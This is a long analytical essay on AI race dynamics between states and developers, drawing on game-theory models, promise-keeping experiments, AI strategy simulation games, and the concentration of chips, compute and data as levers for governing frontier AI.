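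*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the sizes of the prize and the danger determine whether two racing countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In the model, each country chooses between a steady pace and a faster, riskier one. One of them will certainly build AGI first, and both suffer the same harm if either went fast. If only one goes fast, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. A country that speeds up while the other stays slow therefore raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*) times the difference between first and second prize. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the harm to each, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller. For example, if first prize is worth 100, second prize is worth 20, and *x* is 0.2, the gain from speeding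 up is 24. A harm of 20 then gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a harm of 30 gives a trust dilemma.

Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence, if correct, lowers both sides of this comparison, the value of winning the race and the danger of war. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear is unjustified. As with Mueller's point about sabotage, predicting what leaders will do requires knowing what payoffs they believe they face.

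*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Their answers fit both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, since players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. However, players in a trust dilemma need assurance that the others will hold back, while players in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement, and Amodei went on to say that an *enforceable* agreement would be very hard to get.

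### When a promise holds in a repeated game

A promise can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other racing, then races in every later round. In each round, a state's payoff is *T* (for temptation) if it races alone, *R* if both hold back and *P* if both race. Each state values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, where the discount factor *d* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient state.

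A state that keeps its promise gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that breaks it gets *T* once and *P* ever after, worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is at least as good if *R* ≥ (1 − *d*)*T* + *dP*, which rearranges to:

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the numbers from the first table (*T* = 10, *R* = 6, *P* = 2), *d* must be at least 4/8, or 0.5. If the winner takes nearly everything and *T* is 30, *d* must be at least 24/28, or about 0.86. Fear of mutual racing makes restraint easier. If *T* is 10 and *P* is −10, *d* only has to be at least 0.2. This assumes that each side believes the other would carry out a threat that hurts them both.

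Cheating often goes unseen for a while. If it takes *k* rounds to come to light, the cheater collects *T* in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The lowest discount factors at which restraint lasts are then:

| | Cheating pays for 1 round | Cheating pays for 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ***T* = 10** | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| ***T* = 30** | 0.86 | 0.96 |

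Faster verification can therefore make a deal possible between fairly impatient states. It helps less when the prize is very large, since a state that could win 30 and would be caught after one round needs slightly more patience than one that could win 10 and would be caught after four. Reducing what a cheater can gain before others respond may then help more. Limits on chips could do this, because a state with few spare chips would make little progress in a round. The other side must also be able to start racing again, so a pause that disbanded every laboratory might remove the threat that sustains the pause.

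The discount factor gives later rounds less weight both because a state may be impatient and because the game may end before they arrive. With *T* at 30, even a perfectly patient state would break its promise if the chance of the game ending after any given round exceeded about 14%.

Abraham and colleagues study this problem directly in a game that ends when AGI arrives. While AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, cooperation can last if the players do better in the meantime by all developing steadily than by all accelerating. As its arrival becomes likely, the players can expect fewer future rounds in which to punish defection, and their incentives move back towards those of a game played once. Promises of restraint may therefore be least reliable when AGI is close.

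Fudenberg and Koh examine slow detection in a different setting. Two firms each advance their technology until they choose to stop, after which they cannot restart. Each step by the leading firm adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never started developing would stop after about 1.9 units of development time, while competition can push the leading firm to about 3.5 at most. Competition can't push it further because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and stop too.

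If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race forever, and faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Only very fast detection makes an early stop stable again. Much of this depends on the assumption that stopping is irreversible. A real laboratory can resume work, so a rival that saw it stop would still have to worry about a restart.

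### Teams, enmity and information

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates that paper's set-up, in which several teams differ in capability and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how safe the winner was. Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

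If everyone's capability is known, the leader can raise its safety level until the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake. That level equals the leader's lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Raising the enmity to 1 increases that chance to 80%. Extra teams tend to raise the danger because they narrow the lead. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random from some range, the expected gap between two teams is a third of the range, but the expected gap between the best two of five teams is a sixth.

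Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information could be dangerous too, because teams that know they are close skimp more on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In their model, states trade safety for performance in a race to deploy a dangerous military technology, under different assumptions about who knows whose capabilities. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the probability of victory.

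This complicates the case for verification, because an inspector who counts chips learns about both a rival's conduct and its capability. In the repeated game, information about conduct helps states keep their promises, but information about capability can start a sprint. It might be safer for inspectors to report only whether a state is within the agreed limit, at least when the race is close.

A leader may also be able to give a laggard a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, so the laggard has something to lose by cheating. Hostility makes such deals harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable.

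### Commitments backed by sanctions

Sanctions change the payoffs. In the first table above, a penalty of more than 4 for breaking a promise would make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint.

The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and their co-authors have studied whether such penalties should apply to everyone or only to those who promised. Their baseline model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), is a race of many rounds to dominate some field of AI. Safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe developers risk a disaster that would harm them. Players in these models tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out an optimal strategy, and the researchers look at which behaviour spreads.

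*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off, since some risks are worth taking for faster progress. As an alternative, it proposes letting developers choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, with penalties for those who join and then break it. This produced socially beneficial outcomes in every short race modelled, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties.

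That is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but these become binding once a developer signs. The result therefore gives little support to a safety framework that a company can rewrite by itself. The baseline also assumes that careless developers mainly hurt themselves. If one of them could cause a disaster for everyone, leaving it free not to sign would be much harder to defend.

### Where the payoffs come from

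In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses takes no such risk but becomes less likely to win against a rival that races. The 15% figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers.

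The model first considers evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology. Racing is the only stable outcome if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

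The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses a simpler rule. If winning is worth *W*, the loss from disaster is *D* and the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone beats a mutual pause only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a trust dilemma once *p* passes 10%. With Roussel and colleagues' 15%, this rule gives a trust dilemma only if disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in their own model. The main reason for the gap is that the models differ on what follows a mutual pause. In the post, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states that pause each still have a 50% chance of winning safely, so they give up much less by pausing.

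Neither assumption is obviously right, and more sophisticated mathematics doesn't settle the matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes its equation for technological progress from financial option theory, but still derives its deployment thresholds from assumed payoffs to a leader and a follower. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reports that adding cumulative existential risks to his model could create conditions for cooperation.

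Roussel and colleagues do try to connect the payoffs to evidence. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes as signs that states expect greater harm from losing control than they used to. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.) This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not how much risk of disaster a government would accept to avoid losing to a rival. The people who decide may also have different payoffs from their states. For example, a commenter on the forum post suggested that a leader might hope superintelligence arrives in time to save him from dying of old age.

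In Roussel and colleagues' model of an evenly matched race, a government that thinks losing control is twice as bad as winning is good could safely agree to a pause if it trusted its rival, while one that thinks losing control is only as bad as winning is good would race even if it trusted its rival. The models cannot show which of these is closer to the governments in Washington and Beijing, and people in such games do not always choose as the theory predicts.

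## Experiments and simulations

In theory, a promise that nobody enforces should not affect how people play a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have tested this prediction in laboratories since the 1950s. They can avoid much of the selection effect there by deciding who gets the chance to make a promise.

### Talk and fines in a shared-resource game

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether groups can govern a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, without an outside enforcer. In each round, eight players each received 10 tokens, or 25 in another version, and privately divided them between the shared resource and an alternative that paid a fixed 5 cents a token. If the group put in *X* tokens, the resource paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, which the players shared in proportion to what each put in.

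The group earns most when *X* is 36, an average of 4.5 tokens per player. If one player then adds another token, she gains about 7.6 cents and the other seven lose about 7.9 cents in total. Every player has the same incentive, and theory predicts that each will put in 8 tokens. The group then gets only 39% of the possible yield, which is the most extra income the resource could provide over the alternative.

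After ten silent rounds, the researchers changed the rules. Some groups could talk face to face, either once or before every round, and then returned to their terminals to choose anonymously. They learned whether the group's total exceeded what they had agreed, but not who was responsible. In other groups, players saw each person's choices under a number and could pay a fee to fine somebody. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives these averages for the 25-token version:

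| Condition | Share of possible yield | Share after the cost of fines | Choices that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | – | – |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk, then a vote for the group's own fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

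(Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives lower yields for two of these conditions, −3% for silent groups and 62% for groups that talked before every round, but the gap is still large.)

Unenforced promises worked far better than the theory predicts. The players seem to have needed to hear each other agree. Working out the arithmetic together does not fully explain the result, because when another researcher told silent groups which choices would earn them most, the effect lasted only one round. The players also used insults to hold each other to the agreement. A remark that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make a cheat comply again.

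When players could fine each other but not talk, the fines brought almost no benefit after subtracting what players paid for them. Players fined each other too often, and some took revenge on people they suspected of having fined them. The same fines worked well after a single conversation. This suggests that a penalty needs an agreement about what it is for, which is a problem for realists who think such agreements have little effect.

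Six groups of experienced players could choose their own fines. The four that did reached the 93% in the last row. The two that declined reached only 56%, and 42% of the choices in those two groups broke the agreement. The fines may not explain this difference, because the groups decided for themselves whether to use them. Perhaps people who already trusted each other found it easier to agree on fines, and six groups are too few to tell.

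The number of players roughly matches the number of frontier AI developers, but the players had much less to gain by cheating. They went home with $15 to $25, cheating gained them a few cents, and a group that had a bad round could recover in the next one. Many people fear that a developer could win a race to superintelligence by cheating once, but no player could win this game that way.

The experiments do hint that people break agreements more often when the temptation is larger. In the 10-token version, groups that talked before every round reached 99% of the possible yield and broke their agreements 5% of the time, compared with 13% in the 25-token version. Ostrom compares the two versions to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and with chainsaws. If the pattern holds, limits on spare computing power would make promises between developers easier to keep, and the funder's two proposals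 would support each other, though it is still guesswork to extend results from stakes of cents to stakes of billions of dollars.

The result holds across experiments. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the typical person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. A company's safety framework is written and addressed to nobody in particular, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, and even that may be too high. Communication also helped more in larger groups, which is mildly discouraging for a deal between two great powers.

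### Why people keep their word

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reduces the problem to a single meeting between two strangers. Player A can stay out, in which case both get $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or the roll was unlucky. A selfish B would take the $14, so A should stay out if A expects B to be selfish.

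When nobody could send a message, 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could first write A a note, 67% did. In a second version, where both players got $7 if A stayed out, notes from B raised the figure from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B made no difference. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that a pledge by the party with the power to do harm is more effective than an appeal from the party at risk.

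These data also allow a rough check on the selection effect. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who wrote a promise went on to roll, against 33% of those who could write but made no promise. That 46-point gap alone might only show that honest people are more likely to make promises. But 34% rolled in the groups with no messages. If writing a note without a promise changed nothing, the people who promised would have rolled about 36% of the time without the chance to write, and nearly the whole gap would have come from the promise. That assumption may be wrong, because being heard may make people kinder whatever they say. Studies of real companies almost never have the no-message comparison group needed for this calculation.

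Researchers disagree about why the promises worked, which matters for organisations. Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises because they would feel guilty about letting others down. Bs who believed that A expected them to roll were more likely to do so. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* found no statistically significant difference in behaviour when the researchers could not link choices to people, so fear of the experimenter's disapproval is not the explanation.

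Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated guilt about disappointing a partner from the promise itself by secretly switching some players' partners after they exchanged messages. The new partner had often received a promise from somebody else. Players knew that this partner expected good treatment, yet they felt much less bound than by a promise of their own. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their word for its own sake.

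If people keep promises mainly because they made them, a company's promise should weaken when a new chief executive takes over, since the successor inherits the public's expectations but never gave the promise. The same applies to a president who takes over a predecessor's agreement. If the main motive is guilt about disappointing people, a successor should feel it too, and publicity that raises expectations should strengthen the promise. Companies can also have written procedures and staff who remember the promise, which a one-hour experiment lacks.

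Some of the benefit of talking has little to do with promises. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and attributed about 74% of the increase to players judging whether the other person was the cooperative type and acting accordingly. This is the sorting function of a promise, and it works best when people can see each other. Two chief executives might learn a good deal about each other over dinner, but they would learn less about each other's investors or about who will be in charge in three years.

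### A norm when breaking it pays

Keeping a promise made face to face is easier than upholding a general norm when the alternative is military failure. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested one such norm, the nuclear taboo, in the survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and the president had to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. Both strikes were expected to kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the researchers randomly varied the conventional strike's chance.

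When the conventional and nuclear strikes were equally likely to work, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. The share rose to about 39% when the conventional strike had a 70% chance of success, and to about 51% when it had a 45% chance. This suggests that about half the public would set aside the nuclear taboo for a large enough military advantage. Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans about a war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would kill two million civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% said they would approve of the attack.

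This supports the sceptics who think the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in the Gulf War because it didn't need them. It is weaker evidence against Tannenwald, whose argument is mainly about officials. Respondents spend a few minutes on an imaginary war, while a president must consider his advisers, his allies and his place in history, some of which might push him towards using the weapon. The respondents also hadn't made any promises to anyone.

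The results are still a reason for caution about polls that show wide support for slowing AI down, which Roussel and colleagues count as a sign that the payoffs are changing. Most people will endorse restraint if the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. A better poll would vary the stated drawbacks at random, for instance by telling some respondents that China would gain a year's lead. If support fell as steeply as it did in *Atomic Aversion*, a government could not rely on public opinion to hold it to a pause.

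### Strategy games about AI

Researchers can't run laboratory experiments on great powers, so some ask people to play them in simulations. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build "radically transformative AI". After almost 200 hours of play, a specialist in expert elicitation interviewed the three lead facilitators about recurring patterns. The findings are therefore the facilitators' impressions, reported in words like "often" rather than as percentages.

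Promises were unreliable in these games. Players running companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, through a partnership with companies in the United States or nationalisation in China. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. Yet games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals, so the facilitators did not conclude that agreements were pointless.

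Every team tried to collect researchers, data and computing power. Control of these inputs affected the outcome but did not determine it. Disruptions to the chip supply, sometimes after fighting over Taiwan, slowed AI development without stopping it and made the world less stable. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of secret algorithms was among the most common events, and a team that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips used to train it.

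The games are also relevant to Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of deterrence. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This fits the claim that rivals would not accept defeat quietly, but fits less well with the claim that the leader would foresee this and hold back. Over the years, the facilitators became much more worried about war. They came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy, and grew more willing to accept China "winning" if such an agreement was in place.

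Several differences could explain why promises failed here but worked so well for students playing with tokens. The prize was much larger within the story, and the last move could decide everything, which weakens any threat of later punishment. Players were also acting for a state or a company. Someone who lies while playing a spy chief has not broken her own word, and may think the role requires lying. Real officials might feel similarly about lying for their country, in which case the games are more realistic than the laboratory experiments. Alternatively, players may find betrayal more fun when nobody gets hurt.

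The designers' assumptions also shape the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built Intelligence Rising partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and its rules make radically transformative AI achievable. Fearon, who doubts that an AI lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent, would write rules that gave the losing bloc less reason to attack. The wars in the game show what people tend to do if they accept the designers' assumptions about the technology, so they are not evidence against Fearon. They are still useful to study because some real leaders may accept those assumptions too.

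Organisers could turn a series of games into an experiment with little extra work. Before each game, they could toss a coin to decide whether teams can inspect each other's data centres, or whether companies must publish a safety framework at the start. Playing 20 games with a rule and 20 without it would probably be enough to detect a drop in the share ending in war from 60% to 20%, but probably not a drop to 45%.

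## Who controls chips, data and talent

Some of the inputs that the Intelligence Rising teams competed for are much easier to control than others. An input is a bottleneck if it is needed, scarce, hard to replace, and something its supplier can refuse to provide. Advanced chips come close to passing all four tests, at least for now. Skilled people pass some of them, while data as a whole clearly passes only the first.

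### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can train a model on it. ASML builds machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus. TSMC uses those machines to make chips designed by Nvidia, Google and others. Memory companies supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together, and a cloud company or developer installs thousands of the finished chips in a data centre.

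The table gives the leading firm at each step. The figures for machines and chip design come from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The fabrication figure comes from *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank that opposes selling scarce chips to China. The memory shares are Counterpoint Research's for the second quarter of 2026, as SamMobile (2026) reported them. The ownership share is for the end of 2025 and comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

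| Step | Leading firm | Its share | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All | None |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 50% | Samsung (33%), Micron |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 66% of AI computing capacity | Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
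| Owning the finished chips | Google (United States) | About 25% | Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, smaller clouds |

The firms that are hardest to replace are the furthest from decisions about particular AI models. ASML could cripple a country's advanced chip industry by refusing to sell to it, but it can't stop one risky training run. A cloud company could cut off a single customer immediately, but the customer could look for another provider. A government that wants to use the supply chain therefore has to choose between powerful measures that affect a whole industry and targeted ones that are easier to evade.

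TSMC had a record 72.5% share of contract chipmaking in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Its position in AI is stronger than that figure suggests, because the figure also covers simpler chips for televisions and laptops.

Nvidia is easier to replace. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and almost 4 million of those come from TPUs, which it designs itself. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But TSMC makes the TPUs too, and they need the same scarce memory, so a developer that leaves Nvidia still depends on the rest of the supply chain. The main supplier outside that chain is Huawei, which turned to other manufacturers after American controls restricted its access to TSMC.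 Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

The scarcest component changes from year to year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was TSMC's packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded, and memory became the limit during 2025, when four American chip designers came to take nearly all of the world's supply. Factory capacity for the most advanced processors was less of a constraint, because those four used only about 11% of it and could outbid phone makers for more. By the spring of 2026 that spare capacity was running out. CNAS found TSMC running its 3-nanometre production lines near or above their planned capacity, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. A policy aimed at one component may be out of date before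 it takes effect, although the same few companies supply all the components.

These companies already refuse customers. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and didn't get it. TSMC also reserves some capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it worries that demand for AI may disappear. Memory makers have similar fears, since repeated gluts have cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. So a few cautious manufacturers help set the pace of AI, but the reasons they give are commercial and unrelated to how careful a developer is.

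### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It starts from chip sales and assigns the chips to owners using company accounts, analysts' research and press reports. It defines ownership informally, so it may count a data centre entirely towards the technology company that runs it, even if outside investors own part of it.

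Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab share their parent companies' chips with advertising systems and, in Google's case, with outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. (SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.)

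| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

OpenAI's figure is based on its own disclosures of how much electrical power its data centres can draw. DeepMind's interval is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips, and DeepMind may well have been ahead.

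Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. These five developers score about 2,200, which is close to an even split. If DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its interval and the others at their medians, the score would still be only about 2,450. (Five firms can never score below 2,000, so it would be misleading to judge this number by the thresholds that competition authorities apply to whole markets.)

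No single developer can therefore determine the pace of AI development by holding back. If OpenAI stopped using its chips, the other four would still have 72% of the group's computing power. They might soon have more, because rivals could rent the chips that a developer stopped renting. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep paying for idle chips. A pause would achieve more if the chips' owners took part or if several developers paused together, but the participants would then face the problems of trust and detection that the formal models describe.

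If all five paused, a great deal of computing power would still belong to others. The median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at about 16 million if chips take three months to install, which gives the five about 38%. If installation takes six months, the stock is about 12 million and their share is roughly half. The rest probably runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models and other workloads. Most of its owners could not train a frontier model within a month, but some might try to catch up if the leaders stopped.

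The leading AI companies' share of computing power is probably growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the world, they would have 40% after two and a half years. Their promises would then cover twice as large a share of the world's computing power.

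Emerson's rule that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it implies that cloud companies have some power over the developers who rent from them, though how much depends on the developers' alternatives. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has signed deals with Amazon and Google. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it agreed to take over the whole of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre belonging to SpaceX, which also owns a direct competitor of Anthropic. With this many suppliers, a developer doesn't have to accept whatever terms one of them sets. But capacity is scarce, so a developer that lost its main supplier might struggle to replace it quickly. The cloud companies also depend on their tenants. SpaceX could lose up to $15 billion a year in payments if it cut Anthropic off.

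### How the chips divide between countries

Computing power is split far more unevenly between countries than between developers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

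A supercomputer's location and ownership don't determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these systems through the cloud. American rules generally allow a Chinese company to rent chips in another country, and those chips don't count as Chinese by either location or ownership.

The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. One adds up the cases alleged in indictments and press reports, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each is likely to sell. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows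 what fraction of smuggling is detected, and the model allows for anything from about 10% to 80%.

The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's. Adding it would raise Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power from just over 5% to just over 8%, and the top of the interval would raise it to only about 13%. Smuggling may therefore greatly affect what Chinese developers can do without changing the global balance much.

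Different trade records give very different impressions. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, and warned that this almost certainly understates the true volume. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

### Why computing power is governable, and where that stops

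*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail the case that GovAI summarises. Two of the four properties it emphasises, a concentrated supply chain and the ability to exclude users, match the tests of scarcity and refusal. The other two concern whether anyone can check that a rule is being followed.

Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes, and needs heavy cooling equipment and a large building. Chips are also easier to quantify than the skill of a research team, because an inspector can count them and look up how many calculations each can do per second.

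Whoever holds a chip can stop someone from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. The American government had no such option in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Governments could use these properties to require cloud companies to report their largest training runs, or to keep an international register of chips. Engineers might also design chips that allow a risky training run only after several parties approve it. Sastry and colleagues disagreed widely about which of these measures would be desirable, and some of the technology still needs basic research. They also warn that controls on computing power could expose personal and commercial secrets and concentrate power among those who run them.

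Better algorithms weaken any control based on chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years. Controls would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it, and a law that applied above a fixed amount of training compute would miss more models with that ability each year. The owners of the largest clusters would benefit from the same algorithms and might stay ahead. Their lead would help only if they could use the delay to prepare defences.

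Training could also become harder to detect. If developers learned to train one model across many scattered sites, no single site would stand out in satellite images. Even when a data centre is visible, outsiders can't tell what its chips are doing. Its owner would have to keep records of how customers use the chips and distinguish AI work from other computing.

Running a trained model (inference) takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that one copy may need only a few dozen chips. Serving a billion users still takes enormous computing capacity, and inference used roughly half of OpenAI's in 2025. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one copy. Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, control over chips can limit how many copies run at once but will not stop a small group from running one.

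Counting H100-equivalents also becomes less informative as inference becomes more important. The unit is based on a chip's peak speed at one kind of arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An inspector who counted only raw computing capacity would have missed much of the increase in what the chips could do.

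### Data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to make

Much of the data that developers train models on is on the public web, where anyone with a crawler can collect it. Some companies also hold valuable private data, such as Google with YouTube and Meta with two decades of social media posts. This data gives them an advantage, but a developer without it can still build a competitive model, as Anthropic has.

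Copyright gives other data owners a legal way to refuse. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other owners have sold licences, and Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for one. In 2025 an American judge held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about a tenth of what it may pay SpaceX for chips in a year. So far, lawsuits seem to have raised the price of data more than they have restricted its use, although courts elsewhere may decide differently.

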